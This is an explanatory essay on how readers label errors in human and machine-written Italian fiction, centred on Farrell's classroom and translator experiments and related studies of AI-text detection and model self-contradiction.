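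Eight students, including Student No. 20, came to a debriefing a few weeks later. Farrell showed them the average scores and gave them a questionnaire. None of them agreed that the faults they had searched for could also occur in human writing. After a class discussion, they answered the same questions again, and four agreed while the other four said "maybe".

### What the students called hallucinations

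Four assessments of Moravia's excerpts reported a hallucination. Farrell found that all the examples but one were unusual or old-fashioned turns of phrase. He quotes one of these, *non posi tempo in mezzo*, an old way of saying "I didn't stop for a moment". The Treccani dictionary still lists a similar phrase, *senza por tempo in mezzo*, as a synonym for "without delay". The remaining example was *custode del passaggio a livello*, the keeper of a railway level crossing. This may look like an invented job to a student today, but Italy had such keepers when the story was set.

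Students made similar mistakes with other labels. All four who complained of technical jargon in Moravia's story cited the same two words, *grassazione* (armed robbery) and *rettifilo* (a straight stretch of road). Another student reported *parabrise* as a non-existent word, but it is French for windscreen and occasionally appears in Italian prose.

Farrell's view that the hallucinations reported in ChatGPT's stories were equally self-contradictions is plausible, because readers have little besides the rest of a story to check a sentence against. It also leads to his advice to drop the hallucination label. If every use of that label in the human-written story was a false positive, and readers could have marked every error they gave that label in the other stories as a self-contradiction, researchers would lose nothing by dropping it.

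The evidence for both halves of this argument is thin. Farrell doesn't quote any of the examples from ChatGPT's stories, so nobody else can check whether the second label fits them. He also doesn't say how he defined hallucination for his students. It might have meant something false about the world, something that makes no sense, or whatever the students already understood by the word. Marking an unfamiliar idiom is clearly a false positive under the first definition, but a student who couldn't make sense of *non posi tempo in mezzo* was at least applying the second.

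It is also unclear how many cases he could examine. The label appears in 13 assessments, four of Moravia's excerpts and nine of ChatGPT's, but only seven students gave examples of hallucination. Some of the 13 assessments may have included no example, and he could not relabel an error without knowing what it was.

It is also unclear why any students reported errors in ChatGPT's stories as hallucinations if the errors were plainly self-contradictions, since "self-contradiction" was already on their list. Perhaps the students didn't understand the difference, which would support Farrell's advice. They may also have used both labels for the same passage, or noticed something that the narrower label misses. Seeing the examples would settle which explanation is right.

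Most importantly, no group of students tried the shorter list. Farrell could have given half the class eleven labels and the other half ten, and compared the false positives. Without that comparison, students who can't call an old phrase a hallucination might just give it another label. The complaints about *grassazione* and *parabrise* suggest how this could happen. Even without the hallucination label, students could still have marked *non posi tempo in mezzo* as "non-existent words", "technical jargon" or "grammar mistakes".

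Farrell mentions internet access as another remedy. He thinks that if the students had been allowed online, they would probably have found that the phrases exist and left them unmarked. That would have been awkward in an experiment on authorship, because the same search might have identified Moravia, but it isn't a problem for a researcher who only wants to find errors.

### How often did students use each label?

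Farrell published the number of times students reported each fault in each story. He gave no rates and ran no significance tests on these counts, so the percentages and probabilities below are new calculations. Raw totals are misleading because six of the stories were machine-generated and only one was by Moravia.

| Label | Moravia (27 assessments) | ChatGPT (151 assessments) |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive repetition | 13 (48%) | 42 (28%) |
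| Verbosity | 11 (41%) | 14 (9%) |
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 11 (41%) | 34 (23%) |
| Blandness | 10 (37%) | 32 (21%) |
| Redundancy | 9 (33%) | 37 (25%) |
| Lack of complex analysis | 7 (26%) | 36 (24%) |
| Hallucination | 4 (15%) | 9 (6%) |
| Low burstiness | 4 (15%) | 48 (32%) |
| Unnecessary technical jargon | 4 (15%) | 2 (1%) |
| Self-contradiction | 2 (7%) | 10 (7%) |
| Non-existent words | 1 (4%) | 1 (1%) |

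Students reported only one of the eleven faults, low burstiness, at a higher rate in ChatGPT's stories than in Moravia's. They reported the other ten at least slightly more often in Moravia's. On average, they listed about 2.8 faults per assessment of his excerpts and 1.8 per assessment of ChatGPT's.

Hallucination seems to follow this pattern, at 15% against 6%. But the numbers are so small that the gap could easily be luck. One way to check is to suppose that the label had nothing to do with who wrote the story. There were 13 reports of hallucination among 178 assessments, and 27 of the assessments were of Moravia. If the 13 reports had fallen at random, the probability that exactly k of them fell on Moravia would be

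P(k) = C(27, k) × C(151, 13 − k) / C(178, 13)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up the probabilities for four or more gives about 0.11. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and its result means that a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in nine. The students' false positives were real, but the counts don't establish that hallucination was a label they used more readily on the human-written story.

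Farrell recommends the label "self-contradiction", and his abstract lists it, with low burstiness, among the features that students more often associated with machine-generated text. Ten of the twelve reports of self-contradiction (83%) did concern ChatGPT's stories, but so did 85% of all assessments. Self-contradiction was reported in 7.4% of assessments of Moravia's stories and 6.6% of assessments of ChatGPT's, and Fisher's test shows no evidence of a difference.

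The difference between ChatGPT and Moravia could easily be due to chance even if the errors that students called hallucinations were counted as self-contradictions, as they might be under the shorter list. If all nine hallucination reports from ChatGPT's stories were reclassified this way, none overlapped with the ten self-contradictions already reported, and the four hallucination reports from Moravia's story were dropped, self-contradiction would appear in 19 of 151 assessments of ChatGPT (13%) and 2 of 27 assessments of Moravia. These assumptions favor the advice, yet a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in four.

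Farrell explains the false reports of hallucination in detail but doesn't discuss the two reports of self-contradiction in Moravia's story. Either Moravia did contradict himself, which would mean that human authors make such errors too, or the recommended label also produces false positives. With only two reports, it's hard to guess how many false positives it would produce in a larger group.

Low burstiness may be a more useful clue, at 32% for ChatGPT against 15% for Moravia, and Farrell calls it the most effective indicator in the experiment. But the p-value from Fisher's test is again about 0.11, so this result isn't firmly established either. In an extra test, six undergraduates looked at the first page of each story, shrunk until it was illegible, and all six picked out Moravia's as different. Farrell thinks this was probably because it contains more dialogue. If so, human and machine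 stories with equal amounts of dialogue might differ less in sentence length.

The clearest gap in the table is for verbosity. Students reported it in 41% of assessments of Moravia and 9% of assessments of ChatGPT, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. A reader who took verbosity as a sign of machine writing would have picked the wrong text.

All these probabilities treat the 178 assessments as independent, but they weren't. One student read all 28 excerpts and so supplied four of the 27 assessments of Moravia. A student who disliked old-fashioned prose could have added to the same count several times. The published totals don't show who reported what, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the test suggests.

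### Sixty-eight translators and three whole stories

Farrell's next experiment, which he ran before the first paper appeared, changed much of this design. On two days in December 2024, 69 professional translators met in Milan and received three complete stories on paper, each with a geometric shape in place of its title. One was the Moravia story again. The others were the two ChatGPT stories that had seemed most human to the students, the imitation of Faletti and the one whose prompt had listed faults to avoid.

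The translators received no lessons this time, and no list of labels. Farrell worried that his training had misled the students, who had found most of the faults he taught them in both kinds of text. The translators underlined whatever had influenced them and explained it in their own words. They knew that none, some or all of the three stories might be machine-generated. One person omitted a score, leaving 68.

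Few of the translators were uncertain, although their average ratings again looked like uncertainty: 4.78 for Moravia's story, 5.61 for the Faletti imitation and 4.22 for the other ChatGPT story. Thirty were fairly sure that a human wrote Moravia's story, rating it 3 or less, and 27 were fairly sure that a machine did, rating it 7 or more. By the same standard, 30 were right and 22 wrong about the Faletti imitation, and 26 were right and 32 wrong about the other ChatGPT story.

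A translator counted as having told the stories apart if they scored Moravia's below 5 and both of ChatGPT's above 5, with a gap of at least four points. Eleven of the 68 translators (16%) did this, and nine did the reverse with an equally large gap.

Farrell calculates that if everyone were guessing, at least eleven people would succeed about 2.5% of the time. As before, this assumes that a guesser considers every possible number of human-written stories equally likely. The figure rises to about 13% when he assumes that everyone believes at least one story is human-written. The eleven successes are therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

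The result shows more clearly that some readers noticed a difference without knowing what it meant. Under Farrell's first assumption, there is less than a 1% probability that 20 or more people would separate Moravia from the other two, in either direction, by chance. Yet of the 20 who did, 11 were right and 9 were wrong, which is hardly better than chance.

Farrell suggests that the nine may have preferred ChatGPT's stories and assumed that the better writer was human. He didn't ask them which story they liked, but his later test makes the idea plausible, because library visitors rated ChatGPT's stories slightly above Moravia's. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) also supports it. Readers in that study compared human and machine translations of the same passages. When they judged a single translation, they correctly identified its source 34 times out of 60, no better than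 chance. But in 28 of 30 comparisons they thought the version they preferred was the human one, and in 11 of those 28 it was the machine's.

### The same words as evidence for both sides

The translators also had trouble with Moravia's vocabulary. Their comments again mentioned *grassazione*, *rettifilo* and *parabrise*, along with *forbito* (eloquent), *paltò* (coat), *cippo* (a small stone pillar) and *impostare* in its sense of posting a letter. Some translators saw these words as signs of human creativity, while others thought a machine had made a mistake or made up a word. As in the classroom, nobody could look anything up, and Farrell thinks their conclusions would very probably have been different if they could have.

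Readers disagreed about more than rare words. One group found the Faletti imitation flat and robotic, while another found it moving. Some translators attributed its simple vocabulary to a machine's limited range, others to a deliberate choice. One translator remarked on the other ChatGPT story's repetitive structure and vocabulary, which Farrell regards as a sign of a machine, but thought a human had written it.

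Some of the most specific complaints were about faults missing from both the students' list and the usual lists of hallucinations. Several translators thought that ChatGPT's Italian showed the influence of English. Italian normally leaves out a possessive when the owner is obvious, so a character sits down at "the" desk, but ChatGPT often wrote "his". In another passage a character fears that a passing car has come to get him, where in Italian one would expect the driver to have come. The English prompt may have contributed, and most of ChatGPT's training data is probably in English too. Farrell warns that the same faults occur in poor human translations, so they don't prove that a machine wrote the text.

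### One contradiction

The translators read whole stories, so they had a better chance than the students of finding self-contradictions. None reported any in Moravia's story. Farrell calls the absence of self-contradictions a hallmark of human-written text, since editors and proofreaders usually catch such errors before a book comes out. But none of the translators reported any in the fault-avoiding ChatGPT story either, although some hinted at clashes of style in their comments.

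The only clear case was the knock followed by a doorbell in the Faletti imitation. Two of the 68 translators noticed it. Farrell finds it "far from subtle", and suggests that more might have seen it if they had been translating the story, since translation demands closer reading. Some also complained that a character, Mr Rogliano, knows something the plot gives him no way of knowing. This is a gap in the story but not a self-contradiction, because he could have found out in events the story doesn't show.

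Farrell nevertheless names narrative contradiction and low burstiness as the two most reliable signs of machine authorship. The evidence for contradiction is a single pair of sentences in one of two machine-generated stories. Nobody reported a false positive in the human-written story, which is encouraging, but one story is little evidence about others, especially unedited ones.

In a preprint, Farrell wrote that future training "should" concentrate on contradiction and burstiness, but he softened this to "could" in the published paper. He also admits there that he didn't record how much experience the translators had with AI tools. This omission matters because Student No. 8 had credited her success to that experience. He looked at age, education, first language and years in the profession, and found no significant link between any of them and the ability to recognize the stories.

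The translators had no labels, so their experiment doesn't test the advice about labels. If anything, it shows what evaluators do when they can object to anything. The translators still wrongly objected to rare words, even without a "hallucination" label to apply.

### Would the results hold for other stories?

Both experiments used the same human-written story. Farrell chose it for its length and because a text from 1954 could not have involved a machine. This was sensible for an authorship test, but the story was also seventy years old, written by Moravia and narrated by a working-class boy from Rome, whose grammar Moravia probably made irregular on purpose. When students reported more faults in it, they may have been reacting to any of these traits. A recent story by a living author would have helped to separate their effects, as would an unedited story, given Farrell's explanation for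 why published fiction has so few contradictions.

The machine-generated stories are also a narrow sample. ChatGPT-4o generated all six stories used in the classroom from one basic plot on 31 August 2024, and the translators read two of those six. The model is more than two years old, and nobody has shown that current models contradict themselves as often in short fiction, or that readers would notice if they did.

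There is better evidence that newer machine fiction still differs from human writing in other ways. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by human authors with stories by five language models, all written to the same 10,272 prompts. A program that looked only at narrative features, such as how the plot works, separated human from machine stories with a score of about 94 out of 100, even after editing had changed the style. The five models' stories were also more like each other than like the human ones. But the program compared tens of thousands of stories, and a reader with three has much less to go on.

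No one appears to have repeated either of Farrell's experiments independently. The nearest studies ask only who wrote a text, and their results vary a good deal:

- In *Riconoscere la scrittura assistita*, an exploratory Italian study of texts by students and by AI, 180 teachers had difficulty identifying the AI's. Familiarity with AI tools affected their accuracy.
- Li and Daems, in *Does the perceived source of a translation ...*, found that student translators working from Chinese into English were reasonably good at distinguishing machine translation from human translation, particularly in literary texts.
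- *Is it Cake or is it AI?* includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of machine-generated academic texts and 64% of human-written ones.
- For *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), a native Italian speaker compared pairs of news articles and picked out the human-written one every time when the other was by GPT-4o, the model behind Farrell's stories.

The last result differs sharply from the classroom result, but the task was easier. The reader saw both versions side by side, knew that exactly one was human-written, and became confident after two or three examples. Farrell's students had about an hour of lessons with a few examples of faults, and had to judge each excerpt without knowing how many were human-written.

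## Why is old or unusual human phrasing taken for a machine's error?

A student who couldn't make sense of *non posi tempo in mezzo* could conclude either that it was good Italian she didn't know or that the writer had made a mistake. If she had been reading a book by Moravia, she would probably have blamed her own vocabulary, because most readers trust a famous novelist to know his own language. But the excerpt she read in the classroom was anonymous and might have been written by a machine, so she didn't have that reason to trust it.

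The task then made the wrong explanation easy to accept. She couldn't look the phrase up. Her lessons had covered the faults of machine-generated text, and her list of faults included "hallucination", so she had a name for the problem as soon as she noticed it. The accurate report would have been "I don't know this expression", but the list had no entry for that.

This account fits the students' mistakes, but nobody seems to have tested it by changing one condition at a time, for instance by giving only half a class a dictionary. Most of the evidence comes from studies done for other purposes, and some of it suggests that the warning mattered less than one might expect.

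The suspicion was reasonable, because language models do invent words. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) examined translations into Irish, a language that builds many of its words from prefixes, suffixes and compounds. GPT-4 produced 0.86 invented words per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and a smaller model produced 2.14. Most were nouns. An earlier editing experiment in English turned up "grasitating", which looks like an English word but isn't one. *Grassazione* looks no more genuine than "grasitating" to a student who has never seen it.

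Some readers also expect machines to have trouble with idioms. One participant in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* had expected AI to translate literally and to "slip up with idiomatic language". A reader with that expectation may take a strange idiom for a machine's error, even if a human wrote it.

### Old words, old facts and bad grammar

The students mistook parts of Moravia's story for machine errors because it used expressions they didn't know, mentioned a job that has largely disappeared, and contained unusual grammar that was probably deliberate. An evaluator needs a different check for each of these causes.

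A dictionary settles most doubts about expressions, but a reader has to know which form of *non posi tempo in mezzo* to look up. *Posi* is a past tense of *porre*, "to put", so the narrator is literally saying that he put no time in between. The Treccani dictionary lists the idiom with *por*, a common short form of the infinitive. *Pericolo nel ritardo* (Bruno, 2020), an article about how Swiss laws express urgency in Italian, quotes two of Treccani's lists of synonyms. Both label another synonym, *immantinente*, as literary, but neither labels Moravia's idiom that way. The idiom also exists with a more everyday verb, *mettere*. *"temporeggiare" meaning in Italian*, a page of Wiktionary data, lists *mettere tempo in mezzo* among the synonyms for stalling.

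*Grassazione* is easier, since it has its own entry. Langenscheidt's *Italian-German translation for "grassazione"* gives *Straßenraub*, which is robbery on the street or highway.

A word's absence from a dictionary doesn't prove that a machine invented it, because small dictionaries leave out rare and regional words and novelists sometimes coin new ones. An evaluator who can't find a word has reason to keep looking or to note that they are unsure.

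An evaluator may mistake *custode del passaggio a livello*, the level-crossing keeper, for an error because they doubt that anyone ever had such a job. The words are ordinary, so a dictionary can't settle the question. The evaluator must know when the story takes place. In the terms of Liu and colleagues' definition, today's Italy and post-war Italy are different reference worlds, and this story should be judged against the older one.

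Judging a text by the wrong period can also hide real errors. If a machine set a story in 1954 and gave a character a mobile phone, an evaluator who judged the story by present-day life would see nothing wrong.

Moravia's grammar needs a third kind of check, which is whether the story explains it. His narrator says *per me, io ci sto*, roughly "for me, I'm in", which refers to the speaker twice. A teacher might correct it in an essay, but it suits a working-class boy telling his own story. ChatGPT's *il suo approvazione* ("her approval") puts a masculine article and possessive before a feminine noun, and nothing in the story explains the mistake. However, a printer could make the same mistake in a human author's book.

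Whether a phrasing counts as an error sometimes depends on who is speaking. In another of ChatGPT's sentences, Emilio fears that Santina may understand *cosa stava succedendo*, "what was going on". Students marked it because formal Italian calls for the subjunctive, *stesse*. The speaker is a third-person narrator with no particular background, so the complaint is fair by the standards of formal prose. If Moravia's boy had said it, the indicative would pass as characterization.

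Looking up a rule can therefore make this type of false alarm worse. An evaluator who checks a grammar book will find that *per me, io ci sto* is irregular and become more confident in a mark she shouldn't have made. She would do better to ask whether the irregularity fits the speaker and continues through the story. The internet access that Farrell recommends would help with rare words but much less with grammar.

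### A label for not knowing

Evaluators can use Scarecrow's two labels for reader issues, Needs Google and Technical Jargon, to report that they don't know something. In one training example, an "800-megawatt photovoltaic plant" in Chile sells electricity at a record low price. An ordinary reader might mark "photovoltaic" as jargon and the figures as claims to check, while an electrical engineer might mark neither.

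Dou and colleagues accept that these labels depend on the reader. Encyclopedic, the label for factual errors, is stricter because the evaluator must already know the statement is wrong, as most people would with "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau".

Scarecrow's evaluators weren't supposed to look up Needs Google passages either. But the rule does less harm there than it did in Milan, since evaluators use the label to record a doubt without accusing the writer of anything. The label also had some basis in what readers want to report. Before settling on ten labels, Dou and colleagues ran pilot studies in which 30 crowd workers reviewed 60 paragraphs, and the early rounds had no fixed list of labels.

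The main study used news articles from January 2020 and collected about 13,000 annotations, each containing one worker's marks on one paragraph. Journalists wrote some of the paragraphs, and four models generated the rest: GPT-2 Small; the larger GPT-2 XL; Grover, which has the same design and size as GPT-2 XL but was trained on news articles; and GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 XL or Grover.

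Larger models made fewer factual and common-sense errors and wrote more coherent text, but GPT-3 was no better than its predecessors at arithmetic, grammar or staying on topic. This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because these models differ too much from current ones for their error rates to be a guide.

The result for the human-written text has held up better. The labels Needs Google and Technical Jargon mark text that readers need outside help with. Although the journalists knew their subjects, evaluators applied these labels to more of their writing than to any model's, at least when all the models used the same settings. Dou and colleagues think the reason is that news contains many specific claims about who holds which job and what happened on which day. Jargon was most common in business, health, science and technology stories.

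Dou and colleagues warn that the pattern may be weaker in other kinds of writing. Fiction has fewer claims that a search could confirm, but the words that troubled Moravia's readers would fit these labels well. *Grassazione* could go under Technical Jargon and the level-crossing keeper under Needs Google. Scarecrow has no label specifically for unfamiliar idioms, so annotators might still mark *non posi tempo in mezzo* as Grammar and Usage or Incoherent.

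Reader-issue labels didn't prevent false alarms under the other eight labels. One researcher reviewed 160 error marks, half on the journalists' text and half on GPT-3's text under its best settings. The researcher set aside marks on stray links and advertisements that a program had copied from the web along with the articles. After adjusting for how common each type of error was, the team estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were legitimate, compared with 9% of those on the journalists' text.

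This looks like a prejudice against human prose, but much of the gap could arise without one. Suppose an evaluator catches 30% of the sentences that contain errors and wrongly objects to 3% of the sound ones. If e sentences out of 100 contain errors, the share of her marks that are correct is

0.3e / (0.3e + 0.03(100 − e))

When a reader marks bad sentences in two texts in the same way, a larger share of her marks are wrong in the text with fewer bad sentences. About 50% of her marks are correct if the text has nine bad sentences, but only about 9% are correct if it has one.

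This may not be the whole explanation. In the real data, evaluators marked about as many errors in the journalists' text as in GPT-3's, whereas the invented evaluator would mark fewer in the cleaner text. Either the stray advertisements accounted for the difference, or evaluators objected more often to correct human sentences. In either case, a published story by a careful writer is likely to contain few real errors, so most of the faults readers report in it will be false positives, whatever the labels are called.

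### What odd wording suggests about the author

Labelling a correct phrase as an error is a different mistake from misjudging whether a person or a machine wrote it. Some of the translators in Milan noticed the odd word *grassazione* and correctly took it as a sign of human creativity. Another reader might correctly decide that a person wrote the story and still mark *grassazione* as a non-existent word. Most researchers who study how wording misleads readers ask them about the author. Their results show what people infer from unusual language, but not how often they would have marked it as an error.

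In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers to judge whether a person or a model had written each of five passages, which were stories, news articles or recipes. Untrained workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then read 150 explanations from the workers who had seen GPT-3's text. Nearly half of the points concerned form, such as style and spelling, and only a quarter concerned content. Workers cited formality, language errors and clarity as evidence both that a person had written the text and that a machine had. One wrote that AI usually "has terrible grammer", while others saw mistakes as a sign of a person. Readers interpret a mistake according to what they think machines do badly, and these workers disagreed about that. Their chance-corrected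 agreement was close to zero.

Clark and colleagues also trained 1,170 new workers, which gives a rough test of whether training people to recognise machine text makes them mistake human writing for it. Some workers received written advice, some practised on three examples with explanations, and others compared three pairs of human and machine passages. Assuming equal numbers of human and machine texts, the published figures imply that workers called human-written stories machine-made about 40% of the time without training, 43% after advice, 40% after the examples and 46% after the pairs.

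For news and recipes, false accusations didn't rise after the advice. They rose after the examples, from about 32% to 39% for news and from about 34% to 39% for recipes, and were about 41% and 44% after the pairs. Seeing samples of machine text therefore seems to have made people somewhat more suspicious of human writing in most cases, and the Milan lessons may have had a similar effect. But even the untrained workers wrongly attributed about a third or more of the human texts to a machine, so the lessons probably don't explain most of the false accusations. The comparison is rough because Clark's workers weren't searching for a list of faults.

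Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) found mistakes that readers had in common. Their paper, *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, reports the six tests in which 4,600 people did little better than chance. The texts were short profiles of Airbnb hosts, freelancers and people looking for a date, half of them generated by versions of GPT-2 or GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on real profiles.

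For 23% of the profiles, at least four out of five participants agreed that a person had written them. Random answers would have produced such agreement on 16%, so the participants weren't just guessing at random. Jakesch and colleagues calculated that if this agreement had come from reliable clues, accuracy would have been 62 to 66%. It was only 50 to 52%, so many participants must have relied on the same misleading clues.

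The researchers compared the features that made readers suspect a machine with the features of profiles that a machine had really written. These are five of the results:

| Feature of the profile | Odds that a reader suspected a machine | Odds that a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | 4% higher | 33% lower |
| Long words | 3% higher | 22% lower |
| Grammar problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
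| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Nonsensical content | 11% higher | 23% higher |

Readers were slightly more suspicious of rare word pairs, although these were considerably more common in human writing. This closely resembles what happened to Moravia, but a rare word pair in an Airbnb profile may be a clumsy phrase or a misspelling rather than an old idiom.

Repetition and nonsense were useful clues that a text was machine-written. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that people who used only these two would have been right 59% of the time. But readers can use the second clue only if they can recognize nonsense, which is fairly easy in a modern dating profile and much harder in an old text. For example, *non posi tempo in mezzo* looks like nonsense to someone who doesn't know the idiom.

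Poetry makes this problem worse. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) asked participants to tell poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the present, from ChatGPT's imitations. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When explaining their answers, they complained 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense, but only 29 times that a machine's poem didn't. The machine's poems were easier to follow, and Porter and Machery conclude that people mistook the complexity of the human poems for a machine's incoherence.

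Typos sometimes help readers identify human writing correctly. In *A moral Turing test*, people distinguished human explanations of moral judgments from those of language models partly by length and by typos, which the models rarely made. When the researchers removed many of these differences, participants found the task harder but still did better than chance. They had benefited from correctly assuming that a machine would write a long answer without typos. Clark's worker, who assumed that machines have terrible grammar, would have taken the same typos as signs of a machine.

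### Readers who know how machines write

People who know machine writing well are much less likely to mistake a rare word for a machine's error. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. They paired each with a machine-generated article on the same subject and asked people to judge the articles one at a time.

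In the first experiment, four people who seldom or never used language models for writing wrongly attributed about half of the human-written articles to a machine. Five people who often used models for writing made that mistake about 4% of the time, although the researchers had given them no training or feedback.

In their explanations, the inexperienced readers treated almost any "fancy" or uncommon word as a sign of AI, while the experienced readers looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". *Grassazione* would probably worry a reader who distrusts every rare word, but it would mean little to a reader who looks for words that ChatGPT overuses, because it isn't one of them.

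Readers' confidence did not reliably show who was right. The inexperienced readers rated their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average, close to the experienced readers' 4.39, so a researcher who kept only the confident answers would still keep many false accusations.

The experienced group judged 300 articles in five experiments. Their majority vote missed only one machine-generated article and never accused a human author. Individuals were less reliable. In the experiment that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the five readers wrongly accused nine of the 30 human authors and missed more machine-generated articles than before. This reader relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, which tended to use different words. Knowledge of how one model writes can therefore become outdated or not apply to another model.

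There are other reasons for caution. Russell and colleagues chose one experienced reader for an almost perfect result in a first trial and recruited the other four for their similar backgrounds. Only the first experiment included inexperienced readers. The human-written articles were edited, modern journalism, with none of the old idioms or irregular grammar that caused trouble in Milan. Still, the difference between 4% and about 50% is too large to dismiss, and it fits Student No. 8's account of how she recognized ChatGPT.

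When marking errors, a reader who is familiar with models can tell that ChatGPT probably didn't write a passage, but not whether *parabrise* is a real word. A dictionary would help with that, whoever wrote the passage. Once she decides that a person wrote it, she may give it the benefit of the doubt, as she would if Moravia's name were on the cover. That would reduce false positives in human text, but for a bad reason, because the same phrase would count as an error or as style depending on her guess about the author. A comparison of error counts would then partly measure those guesses.

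### Software as the judge

Unlike the students, a program that detects machine writing could treat rare wording as a sign of a human author. Unusual word pairs were such a sign in Jakesch's profiles, so a detector that had learned this pattern would count Moravia's vocabulary as evidence of human writing. Plagramme did give his story a low score overall, but it gave one paragraph in the first excerpt a 99% probability of being machine-generated.

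The detectors that Russell and colleagues tested rarely mistook human-written modern journalism for machine-generated text. The commercial program Pangram wrongly flagged 2% of the human-written articles, and GPTZero flagged fewer than 1%. But these results don't show how either program would classify a story written in dialect or one written seventy years ago.

Russell and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models as judges, with and without a guide to the signs that their experienced readers had mentioned. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step without the guide, it mislabeled 2% of the human-written articles as machine-generated. With the guide, it mislabeled about 10%, though it also caught far more of the machine-generated articles. For OpenAI's o1, the guide lowered the error rate on human-written articles from 4% to less than 1%. The effect of such a guide can therefore vary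 by model, and the newer models of 2026 might respond differently again.

Detecting errors is harder to automate than detecting authorship, but a program can find passages that someone should check. Dou and colleagues trained a small model on their evaluators' marks. It found 96% of the words that people had labeled Needs Google, and people had given that label to 59% of the words it marked. The model learned to recognize the kinds of claim that readers look up, without having to determine which claims were true.

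Published tests of how well language models mark errors in historical, dialect or literary text are hard to find. A current model has probably seen far more old Italian than a student in Milan has, so it may well recognize Moravia's idioms. Models may be less reliable in Irish. A model that invents Irish nouns when it translates might also miss nouns that another model invented, or mark a genuine word as an error because it was rare in the training data. A precaution is to run the model first on a published text of the same age and dialect, and have someone who knows the language check every error it reports.

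## Does every hallucination show up as a self-contradiction?

Farrell's advice works only if evaluators who look for self-contradictions still find the errors that matter. A self-contradiction in a factual text proves that something is wrong, because two statements that can't both be true include at least one false one. A reader can know this without looking anything up. But a text with no self-contradictions can still be entirely false.

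Suppose a town's records, which are accurate, state that its library opened in 1931, closed for repairs in 2019 and reopened in 2021. A program summarizes them four times:

| Summary | Does it contradict itself? | What is wrong with it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The library opened in 1931. It closed in 2019 and reopened two years later." | No | Nothing |
| "The library opened in 1913. It turned 100 in 2013." | No | Both sentences are false |
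| "The library opened in 1931. When it closed in 2019, it had served the town for over a century." | Yes | The second sentence is false |
| "The library opened in 1931. It reopened in 2021 with a new café." | No | The records don't mention a café |

An evaluator who marks only self-contradictions will flag the "century" summary, since 1931 to 2019 is 88 years. She will pass the 1913 summary, although it contains more false statements. She will also pass the mention of the café, which may or may not exist. Someone who checks the summary against the records would call that mention an extrinsic hallucination.

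Even in the "century" summary, she can't tell which sentence to correct. If she guesses wrong and changes 1931 to 1913, the text will no longer contradict itself, but both sentences will be false. An editor who aims only for consistency can therefore make a text less accurate.

A contradiction also doesn't always show how many statements are false. Exactly one of "The library is open today" and "The library is not open today" is false, but two different opening dates for the library can both be wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai. At most one could be right, so the contradiction showed that at least two were wrong, though in fact all three were.

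Some apparent contradictions are harmless. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) includes a guide for marking the answers of models that handle both text and images. Under this guide, two claims are contradictory only if they concern the same thing at the same time, under the same conditions and in the same units, and the answer withdraws neither. An answer that identifies an object as a bronze *zun*, a Chinese wine vessel, and ends with "Final answer: bronze *ding*", a cauldron, contradicts itself unless it withdraws the first identification before giving the second. Similarly, a news report can quote two witnesses who disagree without contradicting itself, because the reporter asserts only that the witnesses said these things.

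### One text or several answers?

Each of DeepSeek's three replies about the birthday was internally consistent, so a user who asked once would have seen one date and no sign of an error. The contradiction appears only when someone asks again and compares the replies, which a reader of a finished text can't do.

Researchers sometimes call this kind of disagreement self-contradiction too. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) produce it deliberately in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*. They ask a model to describe a person or thing, then have it write an alternative to each sentence for the same position. In one example, ChatGPT writes that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States.

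A small program extracts the fact from this sentence in three parts, roughly "he", "was born" and the date. The researchers give ChatGPT the description up to that point, along with the first two parts, and ask it to write the next sentence, filling in the third. This time it writes that Freeman was born in 1960. They then ask a language model whether the two sentences contradict each other. They do, and both are wrong, since Wikipedia gives Freeman's birth year as 1957.

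Asking a model to fill in a missing part works better than the alternatives tested. A model asked to rephrase its sentence tends to keep the same fact, while one asked to continue the description may change the subject.

Mündler and colleagues applied this procedure to 360 descriptions of 30 subjects. Human annotators decided which pairs were contradictory and then tried to settle the facts with Wikipedia and web searches:

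| Model | Sentences for which the model wrote a contradictory alternative | Contradictions that online text could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.7% | 35.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 20.5% |

All four models date from 2023, and the stronger ones contradicted themselves less, so current models probably do better on the same subjects. Vicuna's contradictions were the easiest to settle because they often concerned basic facts.

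The right-hand column is a good reason to compare sentences. About a third of ChatGPT's contradictions concerned details that the annotators couldn't check online, but the disagreement still proved that ChatGPT had written something false. ChatGPT also contradicts itself when it is given relevant text from a search. When Mündler and colleagues adapted the procedure to 1,500 short questions, it flagged contradictions in 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers without such text and 12.7% with it. About 84% of the flags in each case were correct.

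Comparing sentences doesn't reveal the right fact, so the researchers have a model delete the conflicting details. Freeman's entry then says only that he was born in the United States. This is safer than choosing a date, but it can remove true statements. For example, ChatGPT called the PlayStation 4 the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles in one sentence and the fourth in the other. The fourth is correct, but the repaired sentence gives only the year of release.

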